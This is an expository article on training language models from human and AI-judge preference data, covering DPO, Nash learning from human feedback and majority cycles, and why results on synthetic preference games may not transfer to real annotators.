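# Training AI policies on human preference data from several annotators, compared with synthetic judges

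## Preference comparisons, preference games and AI judges

Preference training begins after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and, usually, to follow instructions. The developer has the model produce two responses to the same prompt, someone marks the better one, and training makes responses like it more probable. This works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The family of methods that grew out of this idea is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

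At first, people made the preference comparisons. Today another language model, called an AI judge, often makes them at a small fraction of the price. Older methods turn the comparisons into one score per response. Since 2023, some researchers have instead treated them as the payoffs of a game between two models, partly because a group of people can disagree in ways that no set of scores can reproduce. Researchers often test these game methods on preferences they constructed themselves or took from a single AI judge, which can differ a good deal from the preferences of many people.

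### From votes to a preference matrix

Suppose a gardener asks an AI model why the leaves of a tomato plant are turning yellow. Response A is two sentences that name overwatering as the most likely cause and explain how to check the soil. Response B is a list of eight possible causes. Response C is a question about watering and sunlight.

Given such a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Suppose for simplicity that only A, B and C are possible, and that the model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 before preference training. This starting model is the reference policy.

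An annotator reads A and B and picks A. The record of that choice is a labelled pair: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Now let five annotators compare all three responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C. One ranks them A, C, B, one B, A, C, and the last C, B, A. Each person's ranking amounts to a small table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever that person prefers the row's response to the column's. The average of the five tables is the preference matrix:

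| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each entry in the matrix is a preference probability, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another on a given prompt. Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, so the entry in row A and column B is 0.6, and the entry in row B and column A is 0.4. The diagonal entries are 0.5 by convention.

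The averaging loses information. An entry of 0.5 may mean that no annotator cares which of the two responses they get, or that half strongly prefer each response. Halpern and colleagues point out that these two situations can't be told apart with only one comparison from each annotator. Many developers discard still more information by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, which turns both 0.6 and 0.8 into 1.

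The margin of a preference probability is its distance from one half, which is 0.1 for A against B and 0.3 for A against C. (Voting theorists often use the majority's share minus the minority's, which is twice as large.) Margins matter because no one observes a preference probability directly. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, stress that developers must estimate it from a finite number of noisy comparisons, and that a small error can reverse the order of two responses when the margin is slim. If the population were split evenly between A and B, a sample of five votes would still show a majority for A half the time. A sample needs roughly a hundred votes on a single pair for a 60–40 split to be two standard errors from an even one.

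### Scores, the KL penalty and DPO

The standard way to learn from labelled pairs is to give each response a single number, its reward or score, and to derive the preference probabilities from the differences between scores. The Bradley–Terry model does this with the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

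Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The developer fits the scores by training a second network, the reward model, to make the observed choices as likely as possible. This means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the labelled pairs.

In the tomato example, with every pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. These imply preference probabilities of 0.64 for A over B, 0.64 for B over C and 0.76 for A over C, compared with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 in the votes. The model cannot match all three because the score differences for two pairs determine the difference for the third. The misfit is harmless here because the scores still put A, B and C in the right order.

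The developer next trains the policy to earn a high reward. Left alone, that training would push all the probability onto the best-scoring response, so the usual objective contains a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It can be estimated by sampling many responses from the trained policy, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is there than under the reference policy, and averaging the results. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always produced A, which the reference policy produces one time in five, would have a divergence of log 5, or about 1.6. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of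 divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy as of 2026.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tomato policy moves from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.52, 0.41 and 0.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A 99% of the time. The votes are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ determines whether a 60–40 preference becomes a mild tilt or a near-certainty.

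Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Leave the prompt out of the notation and let $h(y) = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, the logarithm of how many times more probable response $y$ is under the policy than under the reference policy. Then:

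$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response that nobody could compute for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference policy and the labelled pairs:

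$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected response higher.

Disagreement among annotators limits how far DPO shifts the policy towards the preferred answer. Suppose the data hold only the five votes on A and B, three for A and two for B. The loss is then lowest where the implied probability that A is preferred is 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching this point multiplies the policy's odds of A against B by about 58, from 0.4 to 1 up to 23 to 1. If the developer had kept only the majority's label, the loss would go on falling as the odds grew without limit. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, mention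 the risk that DPO learns a policy that the penalty barely restrains and that ends up always giving the same answer.

### Cycles and Condorcet winners

In the tomato example a majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. A response that beats each of the others in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes. There need not be one. Take three new annotators:

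- the first ranks the responses A, B, C;
- the second ranks them B, C, A;
- the third ranks them C, A, B.

Each of the three annotators has consistent preferences, yet two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, in which every response loses to another by two votes to one.

Scores cannot express a cyclic preference, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as the decisive weakness of models that derive preferences from score differences, because they impose a consistent order on feedback that may not have one. Fitted to the three annotators, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each real split is two to one. The optimal policy under the reward objective is then the unchanged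 reference policy, the same result as if the annotators had no preferences instead of strong, conflicting ones.

The example shows only that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. How often this happens with real annotators is an empirical question.

### Preference games and the Nash policy

A preference game drops the scores and works on the matrix directly. Two players each choose a policy. Both policies produce a response to the same prompt, and the payoff to the first player is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response:

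$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The second player receives one minus this amount, so what one gains the other loses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a language model towards the solution of this game:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The Nash policy $\pi^*$ is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is highest. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the policy its name. Because the two players' positions are identical, the worst result of $\pi^*$ is exactly one half, so no other policy beats it on average.

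For the five annotators, the Nash policy always produces A. An opponent that also always produces A wins half the comparisons, and any other opponent wins fewer. For the three annotators in a cycle, a policy that always produces A would lose two comparisons in three to one that always produces C. The Nash policy there produces each response a third of the time, so every opponent wins exactly half the comparisons. Voting theorists have long known this solution as the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that it puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner when there is one and spreads it over the competing responses when there is a cycle. It is one of several possible training targets.

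Munos and colleagues use a population of three types to show how differently the two approaches can react to a small change in its makeup. Each type has one preference and is otherwise indifferent: type 1 prefers B to A, type 2 prefers A to C, and type 3 prefers C to B. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, Bradley–Terry scores put A very slightly ahead, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always produces A. If type 1 is instead slightly more common than the other two, the same method always produces B. The Nash policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 in the first case, and these change by about one or two percentage points in the second. A strong penalty would make the switch from A to B less abrupt too, so the contrast is greatest without one.

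Real training does use one. The payoff in Nash learning from human feedback subtracts a KL penalty for each player's distance from the reference policy, here written $\mu$:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \mu)$$

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because it counts in the first player's favour. The constant $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ above. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the unregularised game can have several if the matrix contains ties. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the regularised game's equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a known concept in game theory in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

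At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(P(y \succ \pi)/\tau)$, where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the chance that the response beats one drawn from the policy itself. For the five tomato annotators, $\tau = 0.1$ gives probabilities of about 0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.06 for C, while $\tau = 0.01$ gives A more than 99.9%. A is a Condorcet winner, and the plain Nash policy would always produce it, but the ordinary-looking penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ leaves it with about half the probability. Readers therefore need to know whether a method that "reaches the Nash policy" does so in the game with the penalty or the one without it.

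There are too many possible responses to solve the game by listing them all, so Munos and colleagues approach the equilibrium step by step. They first train a preference model, a network that takes two responses together and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. At each step, the policy generates one response and an opponent generates another. In their main method, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The reward is the preference model's output minus one half and minus the penalty. Calandriello and colleagues later showed that training with a loss on labelled pairs can lead to the same equilibrium. They used online IPO, a squared-error loss related to DPO. If the current policy keeps generating new pairs and a preference model labels them, the minimum of this loss is the Nash policy of the regularised game.

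Annotators take no part in either procedure once training is under way. Each procedure needs preference probabilities for thousands of pairs of newly generated responses, and no pool of annotators could judge them quickly enough.

### AI judges and their two roles

An AI judge is a language model that is given a prompt and two responses and asked which response is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) turned to AI judges because human evaluation was slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* was the first systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The judge could also declare a tie.

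Human preference labels cost far more than AI labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comparison on helpfulness data costs 1.30 dollars from a crowdworker and 1.02 cents when synthetic. The synthetic price includes writing the conversation as well as judging it. At these prices, a thousand dollars buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI data have little noise and more bias.

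The low price also lets a developer have a judge compare the same pair of responses many times. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge, Qwen-3-32B, vote 32 times on every pair and kept the majority's choice. They shuffled the order of the two responses to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. On the helpfulness data, an average of 91.9% of the votes on a pair went the same way. But the votes measure how consistent one model is, not how much people agree. If the judge gave the same answer each time, a preference matrix built from its votes would have a wide margin even for a pair on which people were evenly divided.

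Researchers use AI judges to label training data and to evaluate trained policies. In training, the judge's choices become the pairs or payoffs from which the policy learns. In evaluation, the usual score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the trained policy's response over a competitor's. Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen-3-32B to label the training pairs and a different model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare the trained policies' responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts.

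Munos and colleagues also describe using language models for both training and evaluation. A prompted language model can supply the first version of the preference model, which human labels then refine. For evaluation, a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared their finished policies on a summarisation task. It preferred one version of their game method to a reward-trained baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. They caution that this does not show the game method is better, since the two methods relied on different learned models. A panel of human readers might also have produced a different percentage.

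The same AI judge can label the training pairs and compare responses in the test, but the win rate then becomes hard to interpret. If the judge tended to pick longer responses when labelling, the policy has learned to write long ones, and the judge will pick those again in the test whether or not any reader likes them better.

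## Why success on synthetic preference games may not carry over to people

The easiest way to check whether a training method finds the Nash policy is to test it on preferences for which that policy is already known. In synthetic preference games, researchers write down or simulate the preferences, train a policy on them and compare the result with the Nash policy they calculated beforehand. These tests cost little and will expose a faulty algorithm. But they leave out much of what makes human labels hard to learn from, so a method that passes may do no better than a simpler one when people supply the labels.

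### How researchers build synthetic games

In the simplest synthetic preference games, the experimenter writes the preference matrix by hand. Munos and colleagues, for example, define a game with a three-type population whose shares are 32%, 34% and 34%. Linear programming solves such games exactly, and no annotator is involved.

A simulated population adds random sampling to synthetic preference data. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model without instruction training, for its favourite colour, and restricted its answers to red, green and blue. In their first invented population of five, two members rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. To make each training example, the researchers drew two colours and one member at random and recorded which colour that member preferred.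 Each dataset contains 2,048 such choices. They then trained one copy of the model with a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and another with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which aims at the maximal lottery.

Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red beats green by five votes to none, which gives red the most pairwise votes overall, with 7 against 6 for blue and 2 for green. The reward-trained model produced red almost every time, and the SPO model produced blue. When the researchers removed green, the reward-trained model switched to blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. In another population, which had a majority cycle, the SPO model produced each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model always produced green, although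 there was no more reason to choose it than the others.

These results match the theory, and they show that a real language model can be trained to the predicted distribution over three words.

Other researchers assemble cycles from existing ratings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In its simplest form the vector $v$ has two coordinates, and the log-odds that response $i$ is preferred to response $j$ are

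$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = v_{i,1}\,v_{j,2} - v_{i,2}\,v_{j,1}$$

If every response has the same second coordinate, this reduces to a difference between two scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses instead have vectors of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next around the circle by the same amount, so the vectors can represent a cycle of preferences.

To test this ability, Zhang and colleagues needed cyclic preferences. They built them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses on four criteria. The ratings below, which they print for three answers to a question about an arts centre in Mississippi, show how the construction works:

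| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues collected triples in which the preferences form a cycle only because the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. They grouped these triples into four datasets of 216 to 363 items, each using a different combination of criteria.

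No single column of the table contains a cycle. If each criterion counts as one voter, C beats B by three votes to one and beats A by two to one with one tie, so C is a Condorcet winner. Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles can arise under fixed criteria. They illustrate this with the same example, suggesting that some evaluators might prefer A to B for its accuracy, some B to C because it describes the right institution, and others C to A because it is thorough. But they report no votes, and a majority cycle requires a majority of evaluators, not just some, to hold each of these three preferences.

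On these datasets the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%. Much of this gap was guaranteed, because scores can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so no Bradley–Terry model could have exceeded 67%. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle that someone has put in the data.

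The advantage was smaller on ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. The General Preference Model scored 82.3% against 74.9% when built on a model with 2 billion parameters, and 91.9% against 90.6% with 8 billion. They then trained policies with both kinds and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' responses with its own. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate in all twelve comparisons. Their responses also tended to be longer, and after the benchmark corrected for length, they had the lower win rate in ten of the twelve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the longer answers may be more comprehensive and therefore better. Either way, perfect accuracy on constructed cycles did not predict a clear win,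 even with an AI judge.

### What the construction settles in advance

When the matrix is known, an experimenter can measure exactly how far a policy is from the solution. The usual measure is the duality gap, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, also use. Without the penalty, it is:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

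In the three-annotator cycle, a policy that always produces A has a gap of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, because its best opponent wins two comparisons in three. The Nash policy has a gap of zero. For a real language model and a real population, calculating the gap would require finding the best opponent among all possible policies and having people compare the two. Nobody can do that, so researchers instead measure win rates against a few chosen competitors. A policy can do well against all of them and still lose to an opponent that nobody tried.

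A synthetic game also has few enough responses for every pair to be compared many times. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used 2,048 choices across three pairs of colours, or about 683 votes per pair. With that many votes, a true 60–40 preference is more than five standard errors from an even split, so the sample would almost never get the majority wrong. A sample of five votes would get it wrong 32% of the time. Collecting 683 votes for every pair among 50 responses to one prompt would take about 837,000 votes and cost 1.1 million dollars at the crowdworker price of 1.30 dollars per vote estimated by Banerjee and colleagues. Human datasets therefore have no votes for most pairs and only a few for the others, and a preference matrix based on so few votes can even show cycles that do not exist in the population.

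Many synthetic games also have wide margins. In the cyclic datasets built from UltraFeedback, the preference on each pair is fixed, so the preferred response wins with probability one. In the colour experiment, by contrast, blue's majorities are only three to two, but the experiment guarantees that these narrow majorities are measured accurately.

Synthetic voters also give more stable labels than any group of people, because each has a complete ranking, never tires and gives the same answer whichever option comes first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that training on choices still leads to the maximal lottery when some voters are indifferent, provided that those voters choose at random. A simulation can guarantee random choices, but an indifferent person may habitually pick the first response or the longer one. They recommend shuffling the order for this reason, and they call estimating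 real people's preferences a central open problem for their approach.

Even a simulation with a large and varied set of annotators can leave out real disagreement. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on labels from 100 annotators per task, all of them computer programs. Each program starts from the task's true reward and distorts it in four ways:

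- it chooses between clips with a certain amount of randomness, or none;
- it gives more weight to some moments of a clip than to others;
- it reverses its answer with a probability of up to 20%;
- it declares a tie when two clips earn nearly the same reward.

The synthetic judges often contradict one another, but they all score the robot against the same goal, so their disagreement is error around one shared standard. If half of people want a short answer and half want a thorough one, there may be no shared standard to recover.

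Finally, the same source usually both trains the policy and scores it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked whether their models produced the lottery implied by the invented population, and Xue and colleagues scored theirs with the reward they had used to calculate the labels. This is the right way to test whether an algorithm optimises what it is given, but it cannot show whether the labels differ from what the eventual users want, because no users are involved in the test.

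### What small margins do to a trained policy

The width of the margins matters even when the preference probabilities are known exactly. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The policy trains against a fixed opponent that does the same. Its objective is to beat this opponent as often as possible, minus a KL penalty of size $\beta$. As with the reward objective, the best policy has an exact form, with the average preference against the opponent $\mu$ in place of the reward:

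$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \mu)/\beta\big)$$

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. Half the time A meets another A, which counts as 0.5, and half the time it meets B and wins with probability $p$. Its average is $(0.5 + p)/2$. The average for B is $(0.5 + 1 - p)/2$. The two differ by $p - 0.5$, which is the margin, so the policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{p - 0.5}{\beta}\right)$$

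With only two responses, the difference between the averages does not depend on how the opponent mixes A and B. The formula therefore also gives the Nash policy of the regularised game, in which the opponent is the trained policy itself.

The table below sets $\beta$ to 0.1. The last column gives the number of votes needed for the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy to be two standard errors above one half.

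| Preference for A over B | Probability of A after training | Win rate against the reference policy | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 72.0% | 21 |
| 0.80 | 95% | 63.6% | 54 |
| 0.60 | 73% | 52.3% | about 1,900 |
| 0.55 | 62% | 50.6% | about 27,000 |

When the better response is preferred with probability 0.95, the trained policy nearly always gives it, and a small panel could confirm the improvement. At 0.60, the same method, with the same penalty and no error in the data, gives the worse response more than a quarter of the time. A narrow margin reduces the win rate both because the policy moves less towards the better response and because each move wins fewer extra votes. For small margins, the gain in win rate is roughly proportional to the square of the margin. A researcher who tested the method at 0.95 and then ran it on human data near 0.60 might conclude that it had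 stopped working, even though it had reached its optimum.

Such a penalty would change the result of the colour experiment. If the reference policy produced each colour equally often and the penalty were 0.1, the equilibrium for the first population would be about 64% blue, 31% red and 5% green, whereas Maura-Rivero and colleagues obtained blue with near-certainty.

A developer could compensate with a smaller penalty. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.022 puts 99% of the probability on A again at a preference of 0.60. But the developer has only an estimate of that preference. If five people vote on the pair, there is a 32% chance that most of them choose B, which makes the estimated preference for A 0.4 or less. An estimate of 0.4 gives A 27% of the probability with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only 1% with $\beta$ at 0.022. With the smaller penalty, the policy strongly favors whichever response wins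 the vote, even when most people would prefer the other. Robust Nash training, which Ahmed and colleagues propose, is one attempt to allow for such errors.

Keeping only the majority's choice has a similar effect. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then assigns 99.3% probability to the response that won the vote. The training data look as clean as those from a synthetic game, but if annotators favor one response 60–40, a majority of five votes still picks the wrong one 32% of the time, and the data don't show which labels are wrong.

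The choice of payoff matters as much as the penalty. General Preference Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues use to train policies with their preference model, rewards the log-odds of a preference instead of its probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 0.60 for A leads the policy to choose A 98% of the time, as in the DPO example with three votes against two. An estimate of 0.40 would lead it to choose B 98% of the time. Two methods with the same $\beta$ can therefore respond very differently to the same narrow majority, and a test in which every preference is near 0 or 1 would barely show the difference.

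### Older experiments with both kinds of label

A few studies have trained the same methods on human and on synthetic labels. They used agents and language models far weaker than current ones, and none of them tested a game-based method. They are still useful because they changed the source of the labels and kept the rest of the training largely the same.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert player's demonstrations and from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips and chose the one with the higher game score. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons. Compared with the program's labels, the contractors' labels led to better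 play in Beamrider, similar play in most games, and clearly worse play in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes explain part of the difference. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the synthetic labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors' preferences also differed from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which does not lower the game score, and the agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. No amount of random error in the synthetic labels would have reproduced these preferences. The comparison also favoured the synthetic labels, because Ibarz and colleagues measured success by the same game score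 that was used to generate them. An agent that played exactly as the contractors wanted could therefore still have scored lower than one trained on synthetic labels.

Synthetic labels can make a method look worse than human labels do. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, then repeated the training with a scripted teacher that always preferred the higher total reward. Their own method and one competitor performed about the same with either teacher. A second competitor, which learned its reward in the same way as the first but trained the policy with a different algorithm, did significantly worse with the scripted teacher. With human labels on the locomotion tasks, the two competitors had scored fairly close together, at 62.2 and 67.8 points, so the synthetic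 test alone would have underrated the second. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted preferences as interchangeable.

The most informative comparison for language models is in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes building a simulator that behaves like a group of crowdworkers. The first version, a single prompt to GPT-4, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, so it was a good judge by the usual standard. But it was far too consistent to behave like a group. A single crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels only 10% of the time.

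Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of their labels at random. This raised the variability to 43%, somewhat above the human level. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the methods pushed the learned reward higher, a sign of overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced the fall, but the single GPT-4 judge did not. A developer who relied on that judge would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The judge also made best-of-1024 sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of 1,024 responses, look much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels.

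This does not show that differences of opinion cause overoptimisation. When Dubois and colleagues tested differences of opinion and random label reversals separately, reversals alone also seemed to produce it, although the effect was strongest with both. Noisier labels may simply have made the learned reward less accurate.

AlpacaFarm also provides the best evidence that simulation can work. Its ranking of systems in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human evaluation, where 1 would mean identical order. Some of the systems were easy to rank, since their human win rates ranged from 6.5% for a model without instruction training to 69.8% for GPT-4. Among only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was still 0.94. However, the human annotators were more uniform than most populations, because the researchers chose 16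 crowdworkers from 34 candidates by selecting those who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

A simulator that ranks methods well may still train poor policies. PPO trained on labels from the noisy simulated annotators reached a win rate of 46.8% under simulated evaluation, ten points above the starting model. But when crowdworkers evaluated the policies, the best of these won 43% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the starting model. PPO won 50% when trained on the single GPT-4 judge's labels and 55% when trained on human labels. The single judge's more consistent labels were therefore better for training than the noisy annotators' labels, even though the noisy annotators were better for choosing a method.

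### Which labels trained and scored the game-based methods

The experiments behind the game-based methods rarely involve people in both training and evaluation:

| Method | Source of preferences in training | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback (Munos and colleagues) | A learned preference model | PaLM 2 Large |
| SPO on colours (Maura-Rivero and colleagues) | 2,048 choices from an invented population | The lottery that this population implies |
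| General Preference Optimization (Zhang and colleagues) | A General Preference Model or a Bradley–Terry reward model | GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 |
| Multiplayer Nash, shared preferences (Wu and colleagues) | One reward model, ArmoRM | GPT-5-mini |
| Multiplayer Nash, mixed preferences (Wu and colleagues) | Three reward models | GPT-5-mini |

People did not compare the finished policies' responses in any of these rows. Some of the learned models may have been trained partly on human labels, but the policy is trained only on a model's output, which no longer shows which annotators disagreed with each other. Direct Nash Optimization, another method in this family, used GPT-4 for both its training preferences and its scores.

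Wu and colleagues' work shows that preference labels can be far removed from the problem that motivates a method. They extend the preference game from two players to several because they expect this to suit human preferences that are cyclic or varied. In the version with shared preferences, each policy trains against a mixture of its own earlier versions. This version scored 52.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 48.0% for the best two-player method and 45.6% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of user requests, it beat the best two-player method by 1.2 points.

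But the training preferences came from a reward model that gives each response one score, so they cannot form a cycle. The improvement may be real, but it is not evidence that the method handles cycles better. It must have another source, perhaps the steadier training that Wu and colleagues expect from using several earlier policies as opponents. Their version with mixed preferences is closer to the motivating problem because its three reward models can disagree. However, three fixed reward models are still a small and very consistent population, and Wu and colleagues note that their proof of convergence does not cover this version.

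No published study appears to have trained the same game-based method both on a synthetic game and on human labels that identify each annotator. AlpacaFarm's design, which pairs simulated training and evaluation with human training and evaluation, would suit such a study, but Dubois and colleagues applied it only to other methods. The evaluation need not be expensive. At a preference of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.1, detecting an improvement over the reference policy would take 1,900 votes, or about $2,500 at $1.30 each. Detecting a one-point lead of one trained policy over another would take about 10,000 votes, or $13,000.

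## Choosing human data and finding out why annotators disagree

To train a policy on the preferences of many people, a developer needs labels that show how those people differed. Most public datasets have only one label per pair, or publish a single score that combines several. Even with suitable labels, a 60–40 split is hard to interpret because it may come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, from tired annotators clicking at random, or from people who would accept either answer. These cases need different treatment, so it helps to find out which ones the data contain before training.

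### What the data must record

To find out why annotators disagree, a developer needs, at a minimum, labels from several people on the same pair of responses. Each label should carry an annotator ID, which can be pseudonymous, so that the developer can check whether the same few people dissent every time and test a policy on people who played no part in its training. Annotators should also be able to declare a tie and say how strongly they prefer a response, so that indifference isn't mistaken for an even split between two camps.

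Four well-known datasets meet these requirements to very different degrees:

| | MultiPref | Community Alignment | PRISM | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 10,461 pairs | 233,319 choices, each among four responses | 8,011 conversations | 10,681 pairs |
| **Annotators** | 189 | 3,603 | 1,500 | About 1,000 |
| **People per item** | Four | Ten or more on 2,582 prompts | One | Three to five |
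| **Individual labels** | Yes, marked crowd or expert | Yes, linked to annotators | Yes, linked to detailed profiles | Not in the original release |
| **Ties and strength** | Ties, slight and significant preferences | Favourite only | Ratings from 1 to 100 | Ratings from 0 to 4, aggregated |

MultiPref has the best design for comparing annotators. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, screened partly on their education, compared each pair of responses. They could call a tie or mark the better response as slightly or significantly better (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diverging Preferences*). Each person labelled about 225 pairs on average, which is enough to study individual annotators. But four votes give only a rough estimate of the preference probability for any one pair, because the estimate can only move in steps of a quarter, or an eighth if ties count as half a vote.

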